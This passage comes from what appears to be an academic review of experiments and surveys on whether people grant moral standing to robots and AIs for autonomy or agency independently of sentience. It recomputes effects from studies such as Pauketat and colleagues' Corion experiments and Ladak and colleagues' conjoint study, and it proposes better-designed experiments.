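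The results for feeling are also somewhat unclear, because saying that the robot could feel raised ratings of its agency by 1.37 points, slightly more than saying that it could think did (1.12 points). Participants may have granted more standing to the feeling robot partly because it seemed to have a more capable mind overall.

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment without the negotiation, in which 202 people divided 20 lottery tickets between themselves and the robot. In one round, the robot had to accept whatever they gave it. The table shows the average number of tickets the robot received.

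| | Robot can't feel | Robot can feel |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot can't think** | 3.96 | 7.90 |
| **Robot can think** | 6.62 | 6.06 |

The average effect of thinking was only 0.4 tickets and was not significant. Thinking raised the gift from 3.96 to 6.62 tickets, an increase of 2.66, among robots that couldn't feel, but lowered it by 1.84 among robots that could. These effects largely cancel in the average, which can therefore obscure a substantial effect among robots that couldn't feel, the comparison that tests for isolation. The increase of 2.66 is only about twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck, and a gift of tickets to a robot is a doubtful sign of moral concern in any case.

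The same participants later answered the moral standing questions. This time thinking had a significant average effect of 0.61 points, slightly more than feeling (0.55), and the interaction between thinking and feeling fell just short of significance. The published averages and test statistics fit two patterns. Thinking may have added about 1.1 points for robots that couldn't feel and 0.2 for those that could, or the other way round. Only the first pattern would suggest that people place much value on thinking in robots that can't feel.

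Whether participants suspected that the robot could feel might explain why its ability to think raised its moral standing in one experiment and not in the other. In the lottery experiment, participants attributed significantly more feeling to the robot if they had read that it could think. In the negotiation experiment, the corresponding increase was smaller and not significant. We would expect this pattern if thinking raises moral standing only because people take it as a sign of feeling, but the experiments differed in so many ways that the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

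### Corion with autonomy, sentience, both or neither

Pauketat and colleagues ran the largest crossed tests, using the digital assistant Corion. In Experiment 3, 741 Americans read one set of statements about Corion's autonomy and another about its sentience, first on separate pages and then side by side. The overtime scene and the questions were the same as in the first two experiments. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 new participants but removed the headings that named autonomy and sentience, in case those words suggested ideas that the descriptions were meant to keep separate.

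The Corion with neither capacity produced the least moral consideration in both experiments. We can work out how much each capacity added from the published test statistics and the number of people in each cell. In Experiment 4, the standard error for a comparison across all four cells is

√(1/382 + 1/358 + 1/343 + 1/368) = 0.105

standard deviations. The square root of an *F* statistic is an effect divided by its standard error. For deserved treatment, *F* was 21.40 for autonomy and 8.68 for the interaction. The effects of autonomy with and without sentience therefore add up to √21.40 × 0.105 = 0.49, and they differ by √8.68 × 0.105 = 0.31. That makes them about 0.40 and 0.09. The comparisons between individual cells show that the larger effect is the one without sentience.

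The same calculation gives the rest of the table, which shows how many standard deviations each cell was above the Corion with neither capacity.

| Measure | Experiment | Autonomy only | Sentience only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved treatment of AIs | 3 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Deserved treatment of AIs | 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Fairness towards AIs | 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Fairness towards AIs | 4 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

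The "autonomy only" column shows the effect of autonomy without sentience, and every number in it is positive. For deserved treatment, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.14 to 0.54 in Experiment 3 and from 0.25 to 0.54 in Experiment 4. An effect of 0.40 is a little over half a point on the seven-point scale if answers varied as much as in the first Corion experiment. This is the best evidence so far that describing a machine as autonomous increases moral consideration even when the description denies that it can feel.

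Autonomy added little to a Corion that was already sentient. In Experiment 4, having both capacities produced no significant gain over having either one. The results of Experiment 3 were less clear. Deserved treatment was significantly higher with both capacities than with autonomy alone, but not significantly higher than with sentience alone, and the interaction was significant for fairness but not for deserved treatment. This difference from Experiment 4 may not mean much, because Experiment 3 had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an interaction for deserved treatment as large as the one in Experiment 4.

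This pattern fits Kagan's view, but it could also arise if participants still doubted that the autonomous Corion feels nothing. The general wording of the moral questions could also explain it. Once participants have thought of one AI that deserves respect, they may agree more strongly that "robots/AIs" deserve it, and a second reason to respect the same AI may not change their answer. In that case, the lack of a further increase would be due to the wording of the questions, not to how much participants think Corion matters.

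Telling participants whether Corion could feel greatly reduced autonomy's effect on sentience ratings but didn't eliminate it. Autonomy still raised the ratings by about 0.25 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.30 in the first Corion experiment. In both crossed experiments, autonomy also made AI seem more harmful, while sentience did not, so perceived danger may have hidden part of autonomy's effect on moral concern.

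Pauketat and colleagues then combined their four experiments in a meta-analysis of 42 effects on seven outcomes. On average, describing Corion as sentient changed the outcomes by 0.90 standard deviations, and describing it as autonomous changed them by 0.70. The researchers conclude that sentience has more influence than autonomy on reactions to AI.

That conclusion is about reactions in general, measured by seven outcomes that include how autonomous, sentient and mentally capable Corion seemed, how harmful AI seemed, and whether participants wanted to ban advanced AI. Sentience still had more influence when Pauketat and colleagues left out the autonomy and sentience ratings. But they kept the overall mind ratings, which favoured sentience because they correlated with the sentience ratings at between 0.84 and 0.89. Sentience had a much smaller advantage on the moral questions. For deserved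 treatment in Experiment 4, the average effects were about 0.28 for sentience and 0.24 for autonomy, and machines with only sentience scored almost the same as machines with only autonomy. The meta-analysis gives little reason to think that people value sentience much more than autonomy in machines, and it doesn't test whether autonomy matters without sentience.

### Could participants imagine an autonomous Corion without sentience?

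The isolation test depends on participants making sense of an autonomous machine that isn't sentient. The Corion descriptions made this difficult. The example of the non-sentient Corion leaves it "unable to perceive the world around them", but the autonomous Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room. A Corion that is autonomous but not sentient would therefore respond to a breeze it can't detect.

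Participants might treat the timing as a coincidence, or suppose that Corion contains something like a thermostat, which detects temperature but doesn't count as a sense. Neither interpretation would harm the experiment. But participants might also decide that Corion must perceive the breeze, which would make them doubt that it was non-sentient in the cell where the researchers most needed them to believe it. An open question such as "How did Corion know that the temperature had changed?" would show how common each interpretation was.

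Removing perception along with pleasure and pain also makes the results harder to apply to the philosophical dispute. The non-sentient Corion is closer to a zombie than to a Vulcan, so lower concern for it could reflect its lack of consciousness or perception, not only its lack of pleasure and pain.

The Corion with neither capacity is also a strange comparison, because participants read a long series of statements about what it can't do, followed by an example in which it is switched off. Digital assistants are not usually introduced like this. Perhaps denying both capacities made AIs seem unusually lifeless, and mentioning either one only brought concern back to normal. A fifth group could read only about Corion's job, with no statements about autonomy or sentience. If that group showed as much concern as people who read about the autonomous Corion, we would know that denying autonomy had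 lowered concern, rather than that autonomy had raised it.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people find the sentient Corion without autonomy harder to imagine than the other three, because few familiar examples exist. Their nearest example is organoid intelligence, which means computing systems that use lab-grown brain tissue. Participants who couldn't picture a machine that feels but never acts on its own may have assumed it had some autonomy. This would make the measured effect of adding autonomy to a sentient machine smaller than the real effect, and could account for part of the interaction. It would not affect the isolation test, which doesn't use this version of Corion.

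Researchers could easily fix the conflict over the breeze and the comparison with a switched-off Corion. They could give every version the same sensors, keep Corion running all day, and make the autonomous and non-autonomous versions differ only in who chooses what Corion reads.

### Separating consciousness from pleasure and pain

Lee and colleagues denied that their robot had emotions, and Pauketat and colleagues denied nearly everything that people associate with sentience. Neither study compared a conscious machine that feels nothing good or bad with a machine that has no experience at all. An experiment could make this comparison by using three levels of experience instead of two: no experience, consciousness without good or bad feelings, and consciousness with them. Combining each level with the self-directed and staff-directed versions of the parcel-sorting robot would give six conditions.

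All six descriptions would begin by saying that cameras and other sensors guide the robot's work. They would continue in one of three ways:

- **No experience:** "The robot has no experiences of any kind, just as a stone has none."
- **Conscious, without pleasure or pain:** "The robot consciously sees the warehouse and consciously thinks about its tasks. None of its experiences ever feels good or bad, even slightly, and it has no emotions."
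- **Sentient:** "The robot consciously sees the warehouse and consciously thinks about its tasks. Some of its experiences feel good, and others feel bad."

The main question would be whether destroying the robot wrongs the robot itself. Someone who shares Smithies's view should deny standing to both self-directed robots that lack feelings. Someone who shares Chalmers's view should grant standing to the conscious one and probably deny it to the one with no experience. Someone who agrees with Kagan should grant it to both. An experiment with only two levels of sentience can't distinguish Smithies's view from Chalmers's if its non-sentient machine has no experience, because both philosophers are inclined to deny that machine standing.

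The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two cells, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

people per cell. The autonomy-only effect in Experiment 4 was 0.40, which would need about 100 people per cell. But better-matched descriptions may produce smaller effects, so 0.25 is a safer target. The table gives approximate sample sizes for an effect of that size.

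| Question | Comparison | People per cell | Total in six cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does self-direction count without any experience? | Self-directed minus staff-directed, no experience | 250 | 1,500 |
| Does self-direction count in a conscious robot without feelings? | Self-directed minus staff-directed, conscious without pleasure or pain | 250 | 1,500 |
| Does self-direction count for more if the robot is conscious? | The difference between those two effects | 500 | 3,000 |
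| Do pleasure and pain matter if the robot is already conscious? | Sentient minus conscious without pleasure or pain, averaged over both kinds of direction | 125 | 750 |

A study to answer all four questions therefore needs about 3,000 people, or 3,300 if a tenth fail attention checks. The researchers should also choose one comparison as their main test before collecting data, because testing several increases the chance of a false positive.

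The larger sample would also make a null result more useful. Some of these philosophical positions predict that self-direction makes no difference in certain cells, and a small study that finds no significant difference can't support such a prediction. With 500 people per cell, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.12 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out effects close to 0.40.

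Putting only 125 people in each of the two sentient cells and keeping 500 in each of the other four, for a total of 2,250, would save money. This is better than showing all six robots to each participant, which would require far fewer people but would let them notice which sentences changed, and they might then answer according to the theory they thought the researchers were testing. The sentient cells are still needed to check the descriptions and the moral question. If participants showed no more concern for a robot that can suffer than for one that can't, one or the other had probably failed, and a lack of concern for the other robots would mean very little.

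## Comparing many features at once

A crossed experiment needs enough participants for every combination of features, so it becomes impractical with more than two or three features. In a 2024 study, Ladak and colleagues compared 11 features, which can be combined to describe 157,464 different machines. A fully crossed experiment with 250 people for each machine would need about 39 million participants. They instead ran a conjoint experiment with 1,163 participants.

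In a conjoint experiment, participants read two descriptions, called profiles, side by side and choose one. A computer sets the features of each profile at random, and participants repeat the task with new profiles. Marketing researchers have used the method since the 1970s to find out what buyers want. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto applied it to imaginary presidential candidates in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. Their eight traits allowed 186,624 different candidates, but the 311 participants judged only 3,466 profiles. That was enough because random assignment gives rich and poor candidates, on average, the same mix of ages, religions and professions. If people choose rich candidates more often, differences in those other traits can't be the reason.

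### The average effect of one feature

Suppose a participant sees six pairs of robots and says which robot in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. Each robot is described as either self-directed (it sets its own tasks) or staff-directed (staff set its tasks), and as either able or unable to feel pleasure and pain. The answers below are invented.

| Pair | Robot A | Robot B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
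| 1 | Self-directed, feels | Staff-directed, doesn't feel | A |
| 2 | Self-directed, doesn't feel | Staff-directed, feels | B |
| 3 | Staff-directed, feels | Self-directed, feels | B |
| 4 | Staff-directed, doesn't feel | Self-directed, doesn't feel | B |
| 5 | Self-directed, doesn't feel | Self-directed, feels | B |
| 6 | Staff-directed, doesn't feel | Staff-directed, feels | B |

The participant chooses self-directed robots four of the six times they appear, and staff-directed robots two of six. The effect of self-direction is therefore 4/6 − 2/6, or 33 percentage points. The same calculation for feeling gives 5/6 − 1/6, or 67 points.

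These are estimates of the average marginal component effect, which is the change that a feature makes to the probability that people choose a profile, averaged over everything else about that profile and its rival. Let *Y* be 1 if the participant chooses the profile and 0 if she doesn't, and let *R* stand for all the other features of both profiles. The effect is

E[*Y*(feature present, *R*) − *Y*(feature absent, *R*)],

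where E means the average over participants and over the possible values of *R*. If the computer sets every feature independently, subtracting one share from the other, as above, gives an unbiased estimate. Real studies need many participants, and their margins of error have to allow for the fact that one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

This effect is easy to misread. The participant in the table always protects a robot that feels, and considers who sets the tasks only to break ties. Self-direction still scores 33 points, even though she would harm the self-directed robot in pair 2.

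### Eleven features of artificial beings

Ladak and colleagues chose their features partly from earlier research and partly from a preliminary study, in which people rated how important 24 features were for moral consideration. They left out "having goals" because people often treat it as part of intelligence. Each of the 1,163 American participants then made 13 choices between two "artificial beings", for a total of 30,238 profiles. To keep the task manageable, the researchers showed each participant only seven of the 11 features, selected at random and kept the same in all 13 choices. That left about 19,000 profiles to estimate each feature's effect.

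Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". The table gives effects in percentage points. The second column is the published effect of "to a great extent" minus that of "somewhat".

| Feature | "Not at all" to "to a great extent" | "Somewhat" to "to a great extent" |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 | 7.5 |
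| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals | Not tested | 8.4 |

A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with no body, and a robot-like body added 6.6. Participants were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose machines that existed for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than machines meant for companionship. The margins of error are about two points either way, so small differences in rank mean little. For example, the effect of autonomy did not differ significantly from the effects of damage avoidance or language.

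The figure for intelligence, 8.4 points, is the lowest, but it covers a smaller change than the others. Ladak and colleagues did not describe any machine as "not at all" intelligent, because a machine needs some intelligence to make moral judgments or recognise emotions. The figure should therefore be compared with those in the second column, where intelligence ranks third, slightly ahead of cooperation. For most features, the full change had about twice the effect of the upper half alone. If the same were true of intelligence, its full effect would be around 17 points, though it is hard to say what an autonomous, cooperative machine with no intelligence would be. This correction matters because the description of intelligence mentioned planning, which brings it closer than most of the listed features to the capacity Kagan has in mind.

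Some participants did not think harming an artificial being could ever be wrong, but they still had to choose. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier write-up of the same data, Ladak, Harris and Anthis compared these participants with the rest and found similar effects for every feature except intelligence. They take this as a sign that the forced choice did not distort the results. But if people who give machines no moral standing rank them in much the same way as people who do, the rankings are weak evidence about standing. Intelligence counted for about seven points more among participants who thought harm could be wrong, but this difference was no longer clearly significant after a correction for the number of tests.

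### Friendliness, human-likeness or feeling

Moral judgment, cooperation, emotional expression and emotion recognition produced four of the five largest effects in the table and the body comparison. Ladak and colleagues call these prosocial features. They suggest that people see AIs as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and therefore give moral consideration only to AIs that show good intentions. This would fit the evidence that harmful animals lose moral standing. They also cite an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in which people hesitated more before switching off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one.

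The explanation works best for cooperation. A machine that acts on moral judgments may also seem safer, but expressing emotions is not obviously friendly. The description didn't specify which emotions the machine expressed, and they could have included rage. A machine that recognises emotions could use this ability to manipulate people. Participants may have pictured warm and sympathetic machines, but the study didn't include a question about this.

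In the earlier write-up, Ladak and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same numbers. They argued that people care more about machines that resemble humans, and that traits seen as basic to human nature, such as emotion and warmth, matter more than traits that separate humans from other animals, such as language and higher reasoning. This view better explains the effect of a human-like body, since a human face doesn't guarantee good intentions. It explains the effect of moral judgment, the largest of any feature, less well. Ladak and colleagues count moral judgment as part of human nature because it involves wanting to do good, but they note that other work classes it as a uniquely human trait, and they expected such traits to have weaker effects. The result therefore supports their view only if moral judgment is classed as part of human nature.

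Another possibility is that participants were looking for signs of feeling. A machine that expresses emotions may seem to have them, and one that acts on moral judgments may seem capable of guilt or sympathy. Even friendliness could have mattered because it suggested feeling. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster in which people attributed more capacity for experience to robots with benevolent intentions than to robots with neutral or malevolent ones.

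Damage avoidance seems to count against this explanation. Its effect was only 12.2 points, although we might expect a machine that tries to protect itself to seem capable of pain. Ladak and colleagues suggest that participants may not have read the behaviour as a sign of bad experiences, because the wording described only what the machine did. This is plausible, since parking sensors help a car avoid damage, but people don't think the car can feel pain.

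Combinations of features could help to decide between these explanations. If cooperation reassures people who feel threatened, it should matter more in an autonomous machine than in one under human control. If expressing and recognising emotions are both clues to the same hidden feelings, each should have less effect when the other is present. Ladak and colleagues found no systematic interactions of either kind. However, only 38% of participants saw any given pair of features, leaving about 1,300 profiles for each combination of the highest and lowest levels. By a rough calculation, an interaction had to be at least 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Autonomy's whole effect was 10.6 points, so the study could easily have missed an interaction large enough to matter.

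### What random assignment leaves mixed together

Random assignment separates the features in a profile from each other, but readers may still infer features that the profile doesn't list, as when the word "democracy" made them think of Europe. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) measured such assumptions in an experiment on imaginary candidates for mayor. Many Americans assume that a Black candidate is a Democrat, and participants' assumptions about party explained much of the effect of race but little of the effect of political experience. A conjoint experiment that left out party could not have shown this difference.

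Ladak and colleagues deliberately left out sentience. Some people think an AI could never feel anything, so the researchers described only functions and behaviour, and let participants who thought otherwise infer feelings from them. This is a sensible way to study how people would react to such machines, but it means the 10.6 points for autonomy include the effect of any feelings that participants inferred from autonomy. The Corion experiments suggest that many people do infer them. The introduction may have encouraged such inferences by listing "virtual copies of human brains" among the examples of artificial beings, since participants who pictured a brain copy had good reason to think it could suffer.

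The earlier write-up makes the stronger claim that a human-like body matters in itself. Its reason is that the profiles also described features that suggest a mind. This doesn't follow, because participants could know how much emotion a machine expressed and still think it was more likely to feel pain if it had a human-like body. Also, each participant saw only seven features, so about 40% of those who read about a machine's body read nothing about its emotional expression and could guess at it from the body.

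Each participant saw a random selection of features, so researchers could compare the effect of a human-like body between people who also read about emotional expression and people who did not. A smaller effect among those who read about emotional expression would suggest that assumptions about it explain part of the body's effect. Each description listed the same number of features, so its length could not explain the difference.

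Ladak and colleagues also asked participants at the end whether artificial beings could ever experience pleasure or pain, but did not use the answers in their main analysis. If autonomy affected the choices of those who answered "definitely not" as much as it affected everyone else's, it would be hard to explain this by saying they suspected that autonomous beings could suffer. This would still not show that they value autonomy morally, since some may think that no machine matters and have chosen only because the study required it.

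### Adding sentience to the profiles

A more direct solution is to make sentience one of the features. It could have the three levels from the six-condition experiment: no experience, consciousness without pleasure or pain, and sentience. Researchers would then calculate the effect of autonomy separately among machines described as having no experience and among those described as conscious but without pleasure or pain. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, use the term "controlled direct effect" for the effect of one factor when the experimenter fixes another factor that might explain that effect.

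The effect of self-direction also depends on the rival profile. In the invented data, it is 33 points among robots that don't feel, because the participant chooses one of the three self-directed ones and none of the three staff-directed ones. But in pairs 1, 2, 5 and 6, the participant chooses a robot that feels over one that doesn't, whether or not the unfeeling robot is self-directed. Only pair 4 compares two unfeeling robots, and the participant chooses the self-directed one. Averaging over all the rivals therefore makes self-direction look less important than it is when neither robot can feel.

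It would be better to give both machines in a pair the same level of experience. The choices could no longer measure how much sentience itself matters, so participants should also rate each machine separately. Hainmueller and colleagues asked participants for both a choice and a rating from 1 to 7.

Some combinations make no sense, such as a machine that is sentient but not conscious. Treating experience as a single feature with three levels rules this one out automatically. Researchers can program the computer not to generate others. In a study of imaginary immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues required doctors and research scientists to have at least two years of college. But exclusions make the analysis harder. Suppose memory adds 10 points to a robot's rating, from 40 to 50, and planning adds nothing. If the researcher excludes planners without memory, every planner scores 50, while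 the other robots average 45 because half of them lack memory. Planning then appears to add 5 points. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to compare planners only with non-planners that have memory, and can't measure the effect of planning in robots without memory.

Researchers should therefore exclude only contradictory combinations of features and keep those that are merely surprising. For example, a machine that expresses emotions but feels nothing is coherent, though it may seem odd, and an isolation test requires this kind of machine.

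Isolation also takes more participants, because only some of the pairs can be used to answer the question. The table extrapolates from the precision that Ladak and colleagues achieved for autonomy, on the assumption that precision depends only on the number of usable pairs.

| How the profiles describe experience | Pairs with no experience on either side | Margin of error with 1,163 people | People needed for the original precision |
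|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Not applicable | 2.2 points | 1,163 |
| Two levels, set separately for each machine | 1 in 4 | 4.3 points | 4,700 |
| Two levels, same for both machines | 1 in 2 | 3.0 points | 2,300 |
| Three levels, set separately for each machine | 1 in 9 | 6.5 points | 10,500 |
| Three levels, same for both machines | 1 in 3 | 3.7 points | 3,500 |

If autonomy still had an effect of 10.6 points once the profiles ruled out feeling, even the least precise of these designs would probably detect it with the original number of participants. But the effect could well be half as large, and the design with three separately set levels would then probably miss it.

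A profile that reliably states that a robot feels nothing is also unrealistic, because it gives participants information that people who buy robots don't have. Aklin and colleagues also cite evidence that effects in conjoint experiments tend to shrink as researchers add more features, so an effect from a long list may not be comparable with one from a study of two features. And if sentience changes from one machine to the next over 13 choices, participants may notice that the study is about sentience, and may also stop believing what they read. Pauketat and colleagues checked belief in Corion's sentience with six questions, and a conjoint study could ask similar questions about the last pair of machines.

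Researchers can make the purpose less obvious by keeping the information about feeling the same for each participant. One group could read at the start that none of the machines can feel anything, while another reads nothing about feeling. Suppose autonomy's effect is 10 points in the group told nothing and 4 in the group told that the machines can't feel. Aklin and colleagues point out that this kind of difference can have two causes. Some participants may have taken autonomy as a sign of feeling, while others may think that autonomy matters less in a machine that can't feel. To find out how strongly autonomy suggests feeling, researchers could show the profiles to a separate group and ask them to guess whether each machine can feel, without asking whether harming it would be wrong. The 4-point effect in the group told that the machines can't feel would be evidence that autonomy matters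 without feeling, as long as participants believed what they were told.

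## Asking people what they already believe

Crossed and conjoint experiments depend on participants accepting what they read about a machine's feelings. Researchers can avoid this by asking about beliefs people already have. In a correlational study, participants rate how well various entities can plan or feel and how much they matter morally, and researchers check whether the ratings rise and fall together. In a direct-question study, participants say which capacities matter. Neither method requires anyone to imagine an unfamiliar being, but researchers no longer control which beliefs occur together. Direct questions also assume that people know their own reasons.

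### Agency and experience in 14 AIs

Ladak and colleagues' survey of 26 entities is the most useful correlational study for this topic because more than half of the entities were AIs. Each of the 975 participants saw 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. The agency score averaged two ratings, one for making plans and working towards goals and one for self-control. The moral patiency score averaged ratings of how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much it deserved moral concern. All the scales ran from 0 to 100.

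For the AIs, the researchers estimated an equation that predicts moral patiency from the other two scores:

moral patiency = 17.2 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience.

If two participants attribute the same amount of experience (pain and pleasure) to an AI, but one rates its agency 10 points higher, the equation predicts that she will rate its moral patiency 2 points higher. An extra 10 points of experience would add about 4 points. But people attribute much more agency than experience to AIs, so agency can still contribute more to the total. For an AI rated 30 for agency and 10 for experience, agency adds 6.0 points and experience adds 4.3. The other 17.2 points don't depend on either rating, and are more than the 11.7 that participants gave a rock. Some of the concern people express for AIs therefore seems to have little to do with the minds they attribute to them.

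Participants attributed the most agency to Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, but rated it lower in moral patiency than any of the three chatbots. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the lowest agency score of the 14 AIs but the highest scores for experience and moral patiency. The positive figure for agency comes mostly from differences between people who rated the same AI. For example, participants who saw more agency in Cicero tended to think it mattered more.

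Neither comparison isolates agency. Participants read that Cicero can "use deceptive strategies", and Piazza and colleagues report that harmfulness lowers the moral standing of animals. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency scores also all had physical bodies, while Cicero has none. Comparing people who rated the same AI avoids these problems because they all read the same description, but people who disagree about its agency may also differ in other ways, such as how fond they are of AIs.

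### Six countries

Most earlier research on perceived minds and moral standing used Western participants, so the importance of sentience could reflect a Western moral tradition. In *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (*Psychological Science*, 2026), Bastian Jaeger and Maarten Bosten studied 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. They compared perceived sentience (pleasure and pain) with perceived agency, which they describe as the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships. In all six countries, moral standing was most strongly related to perceived sentience.

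This makes it less likely that the link with sentience is limited to people who grew up with the ideas of Bentham and Singer. The participants came from the online platform Toloka, so they may be more alike than the populations of the six countries, but they are still a much broader test than another American sample would be.

However, the result only ranks the capacities, and sentience could rank first whether agency was substantially related to moral standing or not related at all. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people care mainly about agency, but not against the idea that they give it some weight of its own. Kagan's view is also most distinctive in what it predicts about beings that have agency but feel nothing. Hardly any animals are like this, so a strong correlation between sentience and moral standing across people and animals would tell us little about how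 people judge such beings.

### Why the two attributions are hard to separate

*Animal Images Database* reviews research on how people rate animals' abilities to think and to feel, and notes that the two ratings are positively correlated. When two predictors are correlated, a statistical model has to estimate their separate effects from cases where one is higher or lower than the other would predict. The stronger the correlation, the less information those cases provide.

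Suppose that agency and experience ratings have a correlation of 0.8. The square of this, 0.64, is the share of the variation in agency that experience can predict, which leaves 36% to show what agency does by itself. The variance of each estimated effect is then

1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.8

times what it would be without the correlation. Its standard error is about 1.7 times as large, and a researcher needs about 2.8 times as many ratings to make up for this. With a correlation of 0.95, she would need about 10 times as many. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. In a small study, it can make a real effect of agency look like nothing, or let the estimated effects of agency and experience change places when a few participants drop out.

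Collecting more ratings solves that problem. Ladak and colleagues had nearly 7,000 ratings of AIs, so the standard errors for agency and experience were only 0.01 and 0.02. But more ratings don't help if the questions measure sentience imperfectly. Suppose people care only about sentience, and some of them carelessly mark the wrong point on the pain scale. Because beliefs about agency and sentience are correlated, the agency ratings then contain information about people's beliefs about sentience that the pain ratings miss. Agency will therefore predict moral standing in the model, even though people don't value it.

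We can calculate how large this mistake would be. Let *ρ* be the correlation between people's agency ratings and their real beliefs about sentience, and let *k* be the share of the variation in their sentience ratings that reflects those beliefs. If we measure both effects in standard deviations and the agency ratings contain no errors, the apparent effect of agency, as a fraction of the apparent effect of sentience, is

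*ρ*(1 − *k*) / [√*k* × (1 − *ρ*²)].

With *ρ* and *k* both at 0.8, this is 0.50, so agency would seem to matter half as much as sentience even though people don't care about it at all. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

Careless answers probably had little influence in the survey by Ladak and colleagues. Participants' ratings of pain and pleasure agreed almost perfectly, with a consistency of 0.97 on an index whose maximum is 1. If *k* were also 0.97, the fraction would be only 0.07. But participants can also hide a doubt consistently. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that a robot suffers, but would feel silly admitting it, may choose zero for both pain and pleasure, so that her answers agree perfectly even though both leave out her suspicion.

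Ladak and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could examine only the cases in which a participant rated an AI zero for both pain and pleasure. If agency still predicted moral patiency in those cases, differences in the pain and pleasure ratings could not be the reason, but participants' unstated suspicions that the AI can feel might still explain it.

### The choice of entities

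A researcher can make either experience or agency look more important by choosing which entities to include. Among the non-AIs in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, experience ranged from 4 for a plate to 97 for an adult human, and agency ranged from 4 for a rock to 94 for the adult human. Both ranges were much narrower among the AIs. Multiplying a capacity's range within a group by its effect in the researchers' models gives the largest difference in moral patiency that the capacity would predict within that group.

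| Entities | Difference that experience predicts | Difference that agency predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 non-AIs | 93 × 0.43 = 40 points | 90 × 0.13 = 12 points |
| 14 AIs | 12 × 0.43 = 5 points | 18 × 0.20 = 4 points |

Experience predicts more than three times as large a difference in moral standing as agency does among the non-AIs, but only a slightly larger one among the AIs. This is mainly because people think all the AIs feel very little, so their experience ratings differ little. A study that mixes a few robots with many animals may therefore find that sentience explains most of the differences in moral standing, even if it explains few of the differences between robots. Mixed lists can also confound sentience with species membership. Caviola and colleagues found that most people put humans before animals with equal or greater mental capacities. Humans also score high on everything,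 so including them strengthens the correlation between moral standing and every human-like capacity.

Participants in the survey attributed almost no mind to a river but gave it a high moral patiency score. They attributed high agency and low experience to a corporation, and gave it a higher moral patiency score than any of the AIs. But people may object to harming a river because animals and towns depend on it, and to harming a corporation because its employees could lose their jobs. Neither result shows that people think something without feelings matters for its own sake.

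These entities are still useful because they show what else the question measures. If participants give 60 points to a river, their giving 30 to a robot isn't clear evidence that they think the robot itself can be wronged. Here too, it would help to ask participants for whose sake the harm would be wrong.

The best list for a study of non-sentient capacities would contain many machines that differ in agency but are alike in body, purpose and apparent friendliness. A warehouse robot that plans its own route and an otherwise identical one that follows painted lines would be a much better pair than a chess program and a chess-playing robot with a face. Choosing machines this carefully, though, comes close to running an experiment.

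### A robot, a boy and a toy bear

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, used only three entities in their first two experiments, but two of them happen to make a useful comparison. They told 116 children aged 4 to 13 a story about Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. In the story, someone pushed Drew to the ground and someone called Drew a mean name. The children said whether this hurt Drew and whether the offender should get in trouble. They also rated Drew on four abilities related to agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and four related to experience (anger, fear, hunger and happiness). The researchers then repeated the study with 156 American adults.

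The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot"). The last column shows how much more or less punishment people thought the offender deserved than when Drew was a boy.

| Who judged | Drew | Agency | Experience | How much it hurt Drew | Punishment, compared with the boy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Boy | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.78 | – |
| Children | Robot | 2.19 | 1.75 | 2.40 | −0.15 |
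| Children | Toy bear | 0.90 | 1.25 | 2.04 | −1.02 |
| Adults | Boy | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.27 | – |
| Adults | Robot | 1.79 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.37 |
| Adults | Toy bear | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.86 | −0.93 |

Adults attributed about as much experience to the robot as to the toy bear, and almost none to either, but they attributed much more agency to the robot. Comparing the two is therefore like subtracting "neither" from "capacity only" in the four-cell table, except that participants don't need to be told that the robot can't feel. The robot's agency didn't make adults think it was hurt more. In a model that included all three versions of Drew, experience strongly predicted how much adults thought Drew was hurt (0.77), but agency did not (−0.14, not significantly different from zero).

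Reinecke and colleagues treat the question about hurt as evidence about moral standing, but it is close to asking whether Drew suffered. Someone who thinks we owe respect to a robot that plans would still say it wasn't hurt if it had no feelings. The study found that experience predicts hurt and agency doesn't, but we would almost expect that from the meaning of "hurt", and it leaves open whether agency matters for some other reason.

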